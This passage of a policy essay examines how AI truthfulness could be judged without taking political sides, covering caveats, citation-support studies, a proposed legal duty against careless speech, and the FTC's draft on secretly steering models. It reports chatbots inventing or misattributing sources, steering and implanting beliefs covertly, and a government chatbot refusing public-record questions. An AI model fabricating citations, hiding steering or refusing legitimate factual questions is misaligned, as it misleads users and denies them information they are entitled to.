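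NutraIngredients-USA's *Attorney* (2012) reported that the FDA offered two new versions after the ruling. Both kept the company's claim and added that the FDA had concluded there was "very little scientific evidence" for it. Jonathan Emord, the lawyer who had argued *Pearson* thirteen years earlier, objected that the disclaimer still contradicted the claim. His objection is weaker here than it would have been to the selenium wording, because a drink may reduce the risk of cancer even if there is very little evidence that it does. Still, the dispute shows that arguments over a caveat's wording can continue long after the speaker has won the right to make the claim.

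### Whose doubt a caveat expresses

The disclaimers on selenium and green tea named the FDA, so a shopper could see that the company made the claim and the government doubted it. Someone who distrusted the agency could discount its opinion. The caveats Evans and colleagues use as examples are in the AI's own voice, with phrases such as "it seems to me". If a regulator required that wording, readers could not tell whether the AI was uncertain or was following a rule.

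An arbiter could avoid this by requiring a separate, attributed notice, such as "The certifier considers the evidence for this claim weak." The AI would not have to express a doubt it didn't have, and readers could judge the certifier as well as the AI. But an official label on a political answer might look more like censorship than an inserted "perhaps" would. That visibility could be useful, because people can object to a label only if they can see who wrote it.

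## Source transparency: what can be checked without judging the claim

Readers of a hedged answer still have to take the AI's word for how strong the evidence is. If the AI shows its sources, readers can look at the evidence themselves, and an arbiter can check whether the AI reported it correctly. Source transparency therefore seems the easiest of the three tests to apply without taking sides, but that depends on what the arbiter checks.

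### Four questions about a source

An arbiter could ask four questions about any source that an AI cites:

- **Existence.** Is there such a source?
- **Support.** Does it say what the AI reports?
- **Reliability.** How far should a reader trust it?
- **Selection.** Did the AI choose it fairly from the sources available?

An evaluator can check that a cited source exists by opening a link or searching a library catalogue. Checking that the source supports the sentence citing it takes careful reading, but only of the source. Two economists who disagree about the minimum wage can still agree that a particular paper reports a 1% fall in teenage employment, without knowing whether the paper is right. A false sentence passes this second check if the source contains the same error, and a true sentence fails if the source doesn't mention the subject.

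The reliability and selection of sources are harder to check without judging the claim. An evaluator who calls a minimum wage study unreliable needs a view on what good evidence about wages looks like, and economists on opposite sides often disagree about that too. Calling a selection of sources unfair requires knowing what a fair one would have contained.

Sometimes these judgements are easy. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a European Broadcasting Union and BBC study of how chatbots answer news questions, describes a case in which Radio France asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini replied that, according to a Radio France segment, he allegedly had. The segment was satire, and the link Gemini gave opened a video from the Telegraph, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information in the answer. Anyone can confirm that the link was wrong.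 Hardly anyone would defend a comedy sketch as a source on this question, but most disputes about reliability are between serious sources.

### An accurate answer with missing studies

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. The chatbot replies that several studies have found no significant effect, and links to three. The answer passes the checks for existence and support, because all three studies exist and report what the chatbot says they report. They appeared in respected journals, and most economists would consider them reliable. But the answer misleads the user because it leaves out every study that found job losses.

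To show that the selection was unfair, an evaluator has to compare it with the rest of the research. Suppose the evaluator finds 20 studies, of which 12 found job losses and 8 did not. Three studies drawn at random would all come from those eight only 5% of the time, so the chatbot's choice looks slanted. The developer replies that ten of the 12 studies used an outdated method and shouldn't count. That leaves ten studies, eight of which found no losses, and three drawn at random would all come from those eight 47% of the time. The charge of slant therefore depends on whether the ten excluded studies were sound, which may be what economists disagree about.

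An evaluator can catch some unfair selection without settling that argument. If the chatbot had written that *most* studies find no effect, its three links could not have supported the claim, because none leads to a count of the studies. An arbiter could require an AI to cite a review of the research for any claim about the research as a whole, although the AI might still choose a one-sided review.

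The evaluator could also look at the chatbot's search records. If the chatbot opened eight studies and cited only the three that agreed with each other, the developer should have to explain why. The other five might have been weak. A turnabout test could check this by giving the chatbot the same eight studies with their findings reversed. If it now cited the five it had rejected, it was choosing studies by their conclusions. But this test covers only the studies the chatbot opened. If its search engine never returned studies that found job losses, the chatbot could treat everything it read fairly and still give the same misleading answer.

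### How attribution is measured

Checking support by hand is slow, so researchers have automated it. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested AI agents that search the web and write long reports with citations. Their method has three steps:

1. A program splits the report into sentences and pairs each one with its citation. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program also applies it to the uncited sentences before it.
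2. The program opens each link and retrieves the text of the page.
3. Each pair gets a score of 1 or 0 on three measures: whether the link works, whether the page is about the same subject, and whether it supports the specific facts, numbers and dates in the sentence. A language model judges the last two.

Onweller and colleagues call the last measure factual accuracy, but it measures whether the source supports what the AI says. An AI that faithfully repeats a mistake from its source gets full marks. This would be a defect in a test of truth, but it is an advantage for contested claims because the judge doesn't need to know the right answer.

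The score depends on how the program divides the text. Suppose an AI writes that a wage increase cut teenage employment by 2%, mostly in restaurants, and the source confirms the 2% but doesn't mention restaurants. The sentence would probably score 0 as one claim, but it would score one out of two if the program split it into two claims. If the program also applies a citation to earlier sentences, it can check a sentence against a source that the AI never meant to cite for it.

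The judge can also make mistakes. The researchers reviewed between 50 and 100 of its verdicts by hand to calibrate it, and they warn that language-model judges can be biased, for example towards their own output. For political claims, an arbiter could ask people from each side to check a sample of verdicts. They should mostly agree, since they are only comparing a sentence with a page. If they often disagreed, the test would be less neutral than it looks.

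### How often citations fail

Invented links are the easiest problem to find. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that ten AI systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave in answers to research questions. Depending on the system, between 5% and 18% of the links did not work. They looked for each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and classed it as invented if the archive had no copy. Between 3% and 13% of each system's links were classed as invented, though some may have been real pages that the archive never saved.

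Dead links are also easy to fix. When the researchers gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of dead links in their final answers fell below 1% (from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1). A standard could therefore reasonably require that nearly all of an AI's links work.

Lack of support is much more common. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on 130 research questions, and these are six of their results:

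| Model | Link works | Page is on the subject | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4's links always led to a working page, usually on the right subject, but more than half the time the page did not support the sentence that cited it. Some of those sentences may still have been true. Developers have since released stronger models, so the gap between working links and supported claims is more likely to last than the exact percentages.

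Cited pages supported a smaller share of the models' claims when the models could do more research. For GPT-5.4, the share fell from 79% to 17% when researchers raised the limit on search tool uses from two to 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. An arbiter who rewarded AIs for citing more sources might therefore get more citations but less support for each claim.

The EBU and BBC ran one of the largest international studies of how chatbots answer news questions. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers, partly on whether the source supported the claims. They found that 31% of the answers had significant sourcing problems, which EBU (2025) summarised as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. Gemini had such problems in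 72% of its answers, ChatGPT in 24%, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15% each.

These numbers may not reflect ordinary use, because the broadcasters told the chatbots to use the broadcasters' own journalism where possible, which ordinary users seldom do. The broadcasters' journalists then judged how the chatbots had used it. They knew the material well, but their employers compete with chatbots for audiences and want governments to regulate chatbots. This conflict of interest matters less for checking whether a source exists and supports the claim, because anyone with the answers and the sources can repeat the check.

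The journalists also rated context, meaning whether an answer gave enough background and the relevant perspectives, and found significant problems with it in 14% of answers. This rating comes closest to judging what an answer includes and leaves out, and it depends on which perspectives a journalist considers relevant. When the researchers set sourcing aside, 40% of the answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" still had a significant problem, compared with 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

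The chatbots had improved since an earlier round of the research. When BBC journalists rated answers to the BBC's questions, the share with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. But the EBU still relied on the 2025 results in July 2026, when it called for enforceable accountability from AI companies, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10% of people in an international survey were using chatbots for news.

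Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address (Fortune, 2025). Together, the tools got more than 60% of the answers wrong, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Each question has one correct answer even when the article's subject is divisive, so an arbiter could use a similar test on political news without judging the politics.

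### Who judges reliability and balance

In September 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, examined 168 answers about elections from seven chatbots. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. Even if every link worked and every page supported the claim it was cited for, voters might not have known that a political network was behind the reporting.

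The result depends on which sites NewsGuard decides are partisan, and Novaknown points out that NewsGuard also sells reliability labels for news sources. An arbiter that required AIs to use such labels would give the rating company much of the power the proposal was meant to take from arbiters. It would be safer to require AIs to say who owns and funds a site, where this is on record. People of any party can verify ownership, and readers can decide for themselves how much it matters.

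Balance is harder to check by facts alone. BroBible's *About A Third Of AI Search Tool Answers Are Not Supported* quotes researchers who found that AI search engines consistently gave one-sided answers to debate-style questions, and that some models listed sources they never cited. An evaluator can count the arguments or sources an answer gives for each side, but requiring equal numbers would create false balance on questions such as whether vaccines cause autism.

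### Sources found after the answer

An AI can write an answer first and look for a matching source afterwards, even though a link under the answer suggests that the AI read the page and based the answer on it. Google offered this kind of after-the-fact search for Gemini in 2024. According to its help page, quoted by Wachter and colleagues, users could press a button to search for web content similar to what Gemini had written, and that content might contradict the answer.

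A reader can check whether a source supports a sentence whether the AI found the source before or after reaching its conclusion. But the order affects which sources the AI cites. An AI that has already concluded that minimum wages don't cost jobs, and then searches for a study to cite, will tend to find studies that agree. The citations would then show that someone supports the conclusion, but not why the AI reached it.

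Outsiders can sometimes guess whether a system retrieved a dead link or made it up. Rao and colleagues noticed that some systems' dead links included many real pages that had since gone offline, as one would expect if the systems had used a slightly outdated search index. The archive had no copy of any dead link from four OpenAI models, which suggests that these models composed the addresses instead of retrieving them. The researchers could not confirm this without seeing inside the systems.

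A developer's records would be better evidence because they show which pages an AI opened and when. An evaluator could also hide the three cited studies from the AI's search tool and repeat the question. If the AI gave the same answer but cited three different studies, its answer probably hadn't depended on the original ones, although it may have learned their findings in training or found equally good evidence elsewhere. An evaluator can make both checks without taking a view on the minimum wage.

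### Whether readers open the links

Source transparency protects readers directly only if they look at the sources, and many don't. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The figure is self-reported, and people who click occasionally may not check the claim that matters most. A list of working links can also make an answer look well researched to someone who opens none of them.

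Sources can still help people who never click on them, if others check them. An arbiter could sample 400 of an AI's citations and estimate, to within about five percentage points, what share of its citations support the claims they accompany. An AI could also quote the relevant passage next to each claim so that readers don't have to click. The arbiter could easily confirm that the quotation was genuine.

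### Careless speech and the proposed legal duty

Wachter and colleagues want the law to cover much more than citations. They define careless speech as an answer to a factual question that an average user would reasonably take as true, and that has at least one of seven faults. Four of the faults concern existence, support and selection:

- It gives no sources.
- Its references do not come from the text they point to.
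- It summarises its sources inaccurately.
- It relies mainly on one viewpoint or school of thought, especially in a debate known to have several.

The other three are factual errors, missing context and missing signs of uncertainty. A model should express uncertainty when, for example, it had few relevant sources in its training data or gives substantially different answers to the same question. An evaluator can measure that variation without knowing which answer is right.

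Under the proposed duty to minimise careless speech, companies would have to report publicly on how they align their models with ground truth and draw on plural and representative sources. They would also have to consult local people on especially contentious topics. The public would take part in decisions about retraining and restricting models, so companies wouldn't make those decisions alone. Wachter and colleagues insist that no single body, public or private, should be the sole arbiter of truth. They call their account of truth procedural because it concerns how people investigate and justify claims.

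Existing European law does not impose such a duty. The closest precedent Wachter and colleagues found is a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice in favour of a businessman whose name Google's autocomplete had linked with "fraud" and "Scientology". The court did not require Google to filter its suggestions in advance, but it did require Google to act once it learned of a violation and to prevent similar ones. Wachter and colleagues think the ruling is too narrow for their purpose because it concerned damage to a person's reputation. But its approach would suit citations well. If someone told a developer that its chatbot kept attributing a false finding to a real study, a court could compare the chatbot's claim with the study and order a correction.

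The duty would catch the minimum wage answer that cites three agreeing studies, which tests of whether the sources exist and support the answer would miss. The answer is careless speech because it draws on one side of a well-known debate. But somebody has to decide that the debate is open and which views a representative answer must include, which raises the same difficulties as identifying an expert consensus. Wachter and colleagues concede in a footnote that observers can justifiably disagree about whether an output is careless speech. That is reasonable for scholars introducing a concept, but a company facing a penalty would need to know whose judgement counted. In its review of the proposal, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin similarly finds it unclear what the duty would require of developers.

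The duty's two main requirements can also conflict. On vaccines and autism, plurality might be a reason to include the CDC's revised position, while alignment with ground truth would be a reason to leave it out or explain why it is wrong. Public participation might not resolve this, because Wachter and colleagues object to language models treating truth as a matter of frequency and majority opinion. The list of faults also doesn't include unreliable sources separately. An AI that accurately summarised several bad studies from different schools of thought would violate the duty only if an arbiter found its conclusions false or its context inadequate.

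A legislature could enact a narrower duty that requires working links, sources that support the claims attached to them, and records of what the AI opened before it answered. It could perhaps also require developers to disclose the aims they trained the AI to pursue. A court could enforce all of this without taking a view on the minimum wage, but the chatbot that cited three agreeing studies would still comply.

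## The US attempt to police AI accuracy as consumer deception

Some American officials already want AI companies to disclose the aims behind their models. In July 2026, the FTC proposed that a company may be deceiving its customers if it secretly steers its AI away from accurate answers. Steering means deliberately shaping a model's outputs towards an objective the developer has chosen. The proposal is the closest any standard based on deception has come so far to a real trial, although it comes from an administration with strong views about which aims are suspect.

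### From government purchasing to consumer law

The policy began in July 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under the "truth-seeking" principle, models should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This combines a correctness standard with something close to a calibration test. The second principle is ideological neutrality. The order lets suppliers be open about ideological judgements by disclosing a model's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives it.

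The order lists ideas the administration objects to, including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that the order may well be lawful as a purchasing rule, since a government can generally choose which speech to adopt as its own. They object to applying the same list to products the public buys.

On 11 December 2025, the White House budget office sent agencies guidance on the purchasing principles, titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which is mainly about state AI laws. According to the FTC (2026), the order directed the agency to explain the legal position of state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models".

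The FTC released its draft on 1 July 2026, after a 2–0 vote, and took comments until 31 July. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can give. Such a statement tells companies how the FTC interprets existing law. Coverage from July and August 2026 reported neither a final version nor a case brought under it, so no court has tested the theory, though it has drawn criticism.

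### The FTC's reasoning

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decisions. The FTC applies this rule to AI in six steps:

1. AI companies have led consumers to expect the best answer that current technology and resources allow. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) notes that the FTC takes its evidence from the companies' own marketing, which includes xAI's description of its Grok chatbot as "truth-seeking".
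2. Consumers rely on this. The FTC puts the share of AI outputs that people accept without checking at more than 90%, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026).
3. A company defeats the expectation if it designs its system "to intentionally produce a worse output in service of another objective" and doesn't tell users.
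4. Hallucinations, the false statements that a model makes up, do not count, because the FTC regards them as technological limitations. It also exempts cybersecurity measures and limits on speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect.
5. A company may avoid deception by disclosing what it is prioritising. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) requires the company to make clear that its objectives differ from those consumers requested or would otherwise expect. The further the objectives depart from those expectations, the more prominent the notice has to be.
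6. Obeying a state law is no excuse. If a state requires deceptive steering, its law conflicts with federal law and has to give way. The FTC's main example is Colorado's law on AI and discrimination.

Few people dispute that consumer law covers AI. Sayyed (2026), in *Sayyed Comments FTC AI Policy Statement*, agrees that AI products have no exemption from Section 5 and points to earlier cases in which the FTC pursued companies for claiming their products could replace a lawyer, detect weapons or recognise AI-written text. An investigator can test such a claim by trying the product. The FTC's new draft policy statement is instead about how companies shape their systems' answers, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller objects that the FTC has identified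 no false advertisement or deceived consumer. BCLP counts only one example in the draft that isn't hypothetical.

### Similarities to the three tests

The FTC's stated approach adopts much of the reply to the censorship objection. The agency considers what a company did and what it told its users, and it does not treat honest mistakes as deception. A company could sell a chatbot that always argues against minimum wages, as long as it made this clear.

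However, the FTC means deception about the product, so it would compare a chatbot's design with what customers expect. The honesty test compares the chatbot's statements with what it or its developer believes. The two approaches give different results in several ordinary cases.

| Case | The three tests | The FTC's draft |
|---|---|---|
| A company secretly trains its chatbot to deny job losses that the company believes are real | Fails on honesty | Probably deceptive |
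| A chatbot invents a minimum wage study | Fails on source transparency | Exempt as a technological limitation |
| A chatbot flatly states a claim that it holds at 65% | Fails on calibration | No violation unless the company intended it |
| A company trains its chatbot to avoid answers that discriminate against groups, and doesn't announce it | No violation unless the answers are insincere, overconfident or unsourced | May be deceptive |

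The last case attracted the most attention. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reported on the day of the release that training against discriminatory responses could break the law under the FTC's theory. But the draft would excuse the invented study, though the negligence standard of Evans and colleagues could penalise it and Wachter and colleagues would call it careless speech. A reader who wants reliable information about wages would gain little from the FTC's rule, because most errors that mislead readers are not deliberate.

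### Deciding that an answer is worse

The third step in the FTC's reasoning depends on the word "worse". The FTC doesn't need an opinion about wages if a company's own files show that the company considered its chatbot's new answer false.

But suppose the files contain only an email telling engineers to make the chatbot discount studies funded by employers' groups. After the change, the probability the chatbot gives that minimum wages reduce employment falls from 65% to 40%. The FTC could prove that the company steered the model and measure the effect by comparing the two versions. But it could not say whether 40% is less accurate than 65% without judging the quality of those studies, because discounting poor studies would make the chatbot more accurate.

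The FTC could avoid this problem by ignoring accuracy and asking only whether the company had an undisclosed objective. But developers train models toward many objectives, such as keeping answers short, sounding friendly and refusing to explain how to make poisons, and they rarely tell users about each one. Someone would then have to decide which objectives would mislead a reasonable customer. Because the FTC concentrates on "ideological" objectives, it would have discretion over what counts as ideology.

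Evidence about consumers could narrow that discretion. The FTC could survey chatbot users about which kinds of steering would surprise them. The answers would not depend on the truth about wages, which is an advantage of a deception standard over a correctness standard. But Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF complain that the draft cites no survey, study or complaint data for its account of what consumers expect, although the FTC requires companies to substantiate their own claims. They add that the marketing quoted in the draft contradicts that account. Customers can already see that companies make different promises, since xAI sells Grok as "truth-seeking" and "unfiltered" while Anthropic describes Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure".

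The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, argues that many people expect AI to treat people fairly and to comply with anti-discrimination laws. If so, a company that trained its model to do this would meet consumers' expectations.

The FTC's theory is most persuasive when nobody disputes the right answer. Executive Order 14319 cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including America's Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them, an error anyone could see. *AI Transparency Hidden Design Choices and the Case for Disclosure*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues that Google's "ideological modifications" came to light only because they got basic history wrong. On politics, policy and culture, it says, there is "no objective benchmark" for measuring bias. The paper uses this to argue for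 disclosure, but the lack of a benchmark is also a reason to oppose any rule that requires an official to recognise a worse answer on those subjects.

### Whether an unsteered model exists

The FTC describes AI models as working to "distill all of human knowledge". On that view, a model is accurate by default, and any extra objective its developer adds can only make it less accurate.

*Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), an article from the law firm ZwillGen, replies that AI models have no natural state without steering. A model fresh from pretraining reproduces patterns in its training text, including popular mistakes. Developers have to do a lot more work to make it answer questions reliably, and that work is also steering. ZwillGen asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three chose Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but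 ChatGPT added Albert Einstein while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. It is hard to say which list a model without steering would have given, or why that list would be better.

ZwillGen's example of flattery is more troublesome for the FTC. Models tend to tell users what they want to hear. A developer who trains a model not to do this overrides what some users want but also makes the model's answers more accurate. The FTC's wording could support a finding that this training is deceptive or that it isn't.

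The exemption for hallucinations is also not clear-cut, because developers choose how readily a model should guess and when it should admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues blamed much of the guessing on tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance. A company that keeps rewarding guesses because they improve its test results is accepting more false answers for an undisclosed commercial objective. That fits the FTC's description of deceptive steering quite well, but the FTC would probably treat the falsehoods as technological limitations.

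The critics' argument about baselines is weaker than they suggest, because an investigator can study the effect of one instruction without a perfectly neutral model. If a chatbot recommends its maker's products only when its prompt contains a hidden instruction to do so, the same chatbot without that instruction is a good enough comparison. Developers' choices can also do measurable damage, as when GPT-4 became less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. On contested claims, however, comparing versions shows only that the answer changed. The earlier version's answer on the minimum wage has no special authority, since it came from whatever people had happened to write.

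### "Historical injustices" and "equity"

The FTC warns about a developer who trains a model to correct what the developer believes are "historical injustices" in the facts. It also imagines a company that suppresses accuracy in favour of "so-called 'equity'". Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF conclude from these examples that the agency has marked one side of a political debate as disfavoured.

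The draft's origin helps explain its examples. Trump had asked for a statement about state laws, and the FTC wanted to show that laws like Colorado's conflict with the federal ban on deception. That argument works only if preventing discrimination involves giving false answers. The administration had already taken this position. Tech Policy Press' *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* quotes David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, who in December 2025 called state bills on algorithmic discrimination "ideological meddling".

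A fairness rule can reduce accuracy. Suppose a bank's model correctly predicts that 90% of borrowers in one group and 80% in another, equally large group will repay their loans. If a law required the same prediction for both groups, the bank might use 85%, which would be off by five percentage points for each. A company that did this while advertising the most accurate predictions available would be misleading its customers. But Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF say the FTC has not identified any state law that requires deception.

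Correcting for bias can also make a system more accurate. The ACLU describes a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because the men searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. In ZwillGen's example, developers trained early facial recognition systems mostly on white men's faces, and the systems worked less well for everyone else until the developers used better data. In cases like these, developers can measure whether a correction helped, for example by checking whether the system matches a photograph to the right person. The FTC could have asked companies for these measurements instead of using equity as an example of lost accuracy.

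The ACLU also argues that the FTC is wrong to treat these laws as restrictions on truthful speech, because they ban discrimination in decisions such as rejecting a tenant or a job applicant. Those decisions are conduct, which governments have long regulated.

A turnabout test is one way to check the FTC's own neutrality. The FTC's theory covers a developer who trains a model to play down slavery to encourage patriotism as well as it covers one who trains a model to promote equity, but the agency's best-known examples all concern aims that its political opponents favour. A defender could fairly say that the FTC was answering a question about state laws and that examples don't limit a rule. But companies will still treat the examples as a guide to whom the agency might pursue, so a cautious developer would remove its fairness training and keep its patriotic training.

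### What companies should disclose

The critics argue that the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about what its model says, much as it protects a newspaper's editorial choices. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers. A paper that put ideology before accuracy would have to change its editing or carry a permanent warning, and a federal agency would decide whether the warning was good enough.

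The administration's opponents share this objection with the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) agrees with the FTC that conflicting state rules are a serious problem. R Street cites a count of more than 1,800 pending AI bills, most of them in the states, and fears that California or New York could end up setting rules for the whole country. It would support narrow action against state laws that interfere with interstate commerce. But it opposes "algorithmic speech policing" by a federal agency, which is how it sees a search for outputs distorted by ideology.

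The FTC answers all of these critics that companies can avoid trouble by disclosing their aims. But a company would have to say that it puts some ideological objective ahead of accuracy. If it sincerely believes that its fairness training makes the model more accurate, it would have to state something it thinks is false. Sellers of selenium and green tea made a similar complaint about disclaimers that contradicted their health claims. The ACLU adds that the FTC would keep a lot of discretion even if it enforced only the disclosure rule, because a company could not know in advance what notice would be enough to change consumers' expectations.

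Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF would prefer companies to disclose facts that don't require them to take a side:

- a model card, which is a short technical description similar to a nutrition label;
- the sources of the training data;
- the system prompt, which already exists in writing;
- results on standard tests, once researchers have made those tests reliable enough.

In a 2026 study, 89% of participants supported some transparency about system prompts. ZwillGen would rely on the older rule of substantiation, under which the FTC asks what a company has claimed about its system and whether it has evidence. A regulator could enforce either approach without deciding what is true about minimum wages.

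Publishing system prompts would reveal less than the critics hope, however. Slocum and colleagues implanted false beliefs in a model through training documents, with no instruction in its prompt. A developer required to publish its prompts could still steer its model this way. The America First Policy Institute wants companies to disclose more, including the values and behavioural objectives in their systems. It argues that the government should not decide where companies set the "ideological dial", but that Americans deserve to know where it is set. Such a disclosure rule would cover steering through training, but values are harder to report neutrally than the text of a prompt, because a company could describe almost any objective as "helpfulness".

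Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026), another law firm's briefing, suggests that companies consider whether their internal documents identify objectives that compete with accuracy. Such records would make disclosures easier to check, but a company expecting an unfriendly regulator might write less down.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, views the draft more favourably. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) calls the proposal "an important step" but says that the FTC has overlooked foreign propaganda. FDD found that American language models disproportionately cite state-aligned media when they answer questions about international conflicts. It attributes this to how much of this material is online and not behind paywalls. FDD wants chatbots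 to tell users when an answer relies heavily on sources that an adversarial government controls. It also wants the FTC to treat records of where a company's data came from as evidence for its accuracy claims.

FDD's best argument is that a company could label these sources, and keep citing them, without deciding whether they are right. FDD also cites Pew Research Center research in which people who saw an AI summary in Google's search results clicked on its sources only 1% of the time, so a label in the answer would reach readers who don't open the sources.

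This is close to a pure source transparency rule, and it avoids most of the trouble with "worse" outputs. But the arbiter would still choose which governments are adversarial. FDD's list of states that try to influence AI outputs includes China, Iran and Russia, but also Qatar and Turkey, which is a NATO ally. A rule that covered every state-controlled outlet, including American ones, would leave less room for favouritism.

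### A chatbot that stopped answering

The government's own chatbot soon produced a case that disclosure rules handle badly. On 29 September 2026, Trump launched America.gov, a website that uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to answer questions about federal services and information. Reporters quickly found that it contradicted the president. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) describes how Associated Press reporters asked it about several of his claims. The chatbot answered that official sources do not show that fraud changed the result of the 2020 election, and that recent global warming is largely due to human emissions.

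While Trump was still speaking at the launch, the chatbot began to refuse "political questions". These included whether Congress had impeached him and whether a jury had convicted him of felonies, both matters of public record.

The refusals were inconsistent. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that when Lotz asked the chatbot the next morning who had won the 2020 election, it replied that it did not provide political commentary, "including election results". It told a colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had won, and by the time the article appeared that afternoon, it was giving Lotz that answer too. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that on the same day the chatbot also rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

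It is unclear whether anyone in the administration ordered the change. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that a model might answer or refuse a borderline political question by chance. Gemini and Grok might also respond to the question differently, and the site reuses some answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an organisation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could explain the change, but said the chatbot's guardrails might also be aligning its answers with the president's views. The public can't tell, because the government has not published the chatbot's instructions.

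Suppose that an official had ordered the refusals because the answers embarrassed the president. The chatbot would still pass all three tests, because a refusal contains no claim to judge. The FTC's theory might apply, since a hidden aim would have made the answer less useful. The FTC Act covers businesses, not the White House, but a private company could run a chatbot the same way. The company could then argue that it had disclosed the restriction by telling users that the chatbot doesn't discuss elections.

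An arbiter could object to the chatbot's reason. Calling the result "political commentary" was misleading, because the electoral vote count is official information and the chatbot had reported it the day before. But a developer could easily avoid this by having the chatbot say only "I can't answer that."

Refusals can also favour one side. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, reports in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* that it asked ten commercial models to write criticism of various governments and leaders. The models were more than twice as likely to refuse when the targets were repressive. An evaluator can count such refusals without deciding whether the criticism is deserved, and an arbiter could require AIs to refuse comparable requests equally often. But that rule would address equal treatment rather than deception or overconfidence, and America.gov could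 comply with it by refusing to say who had won any election.
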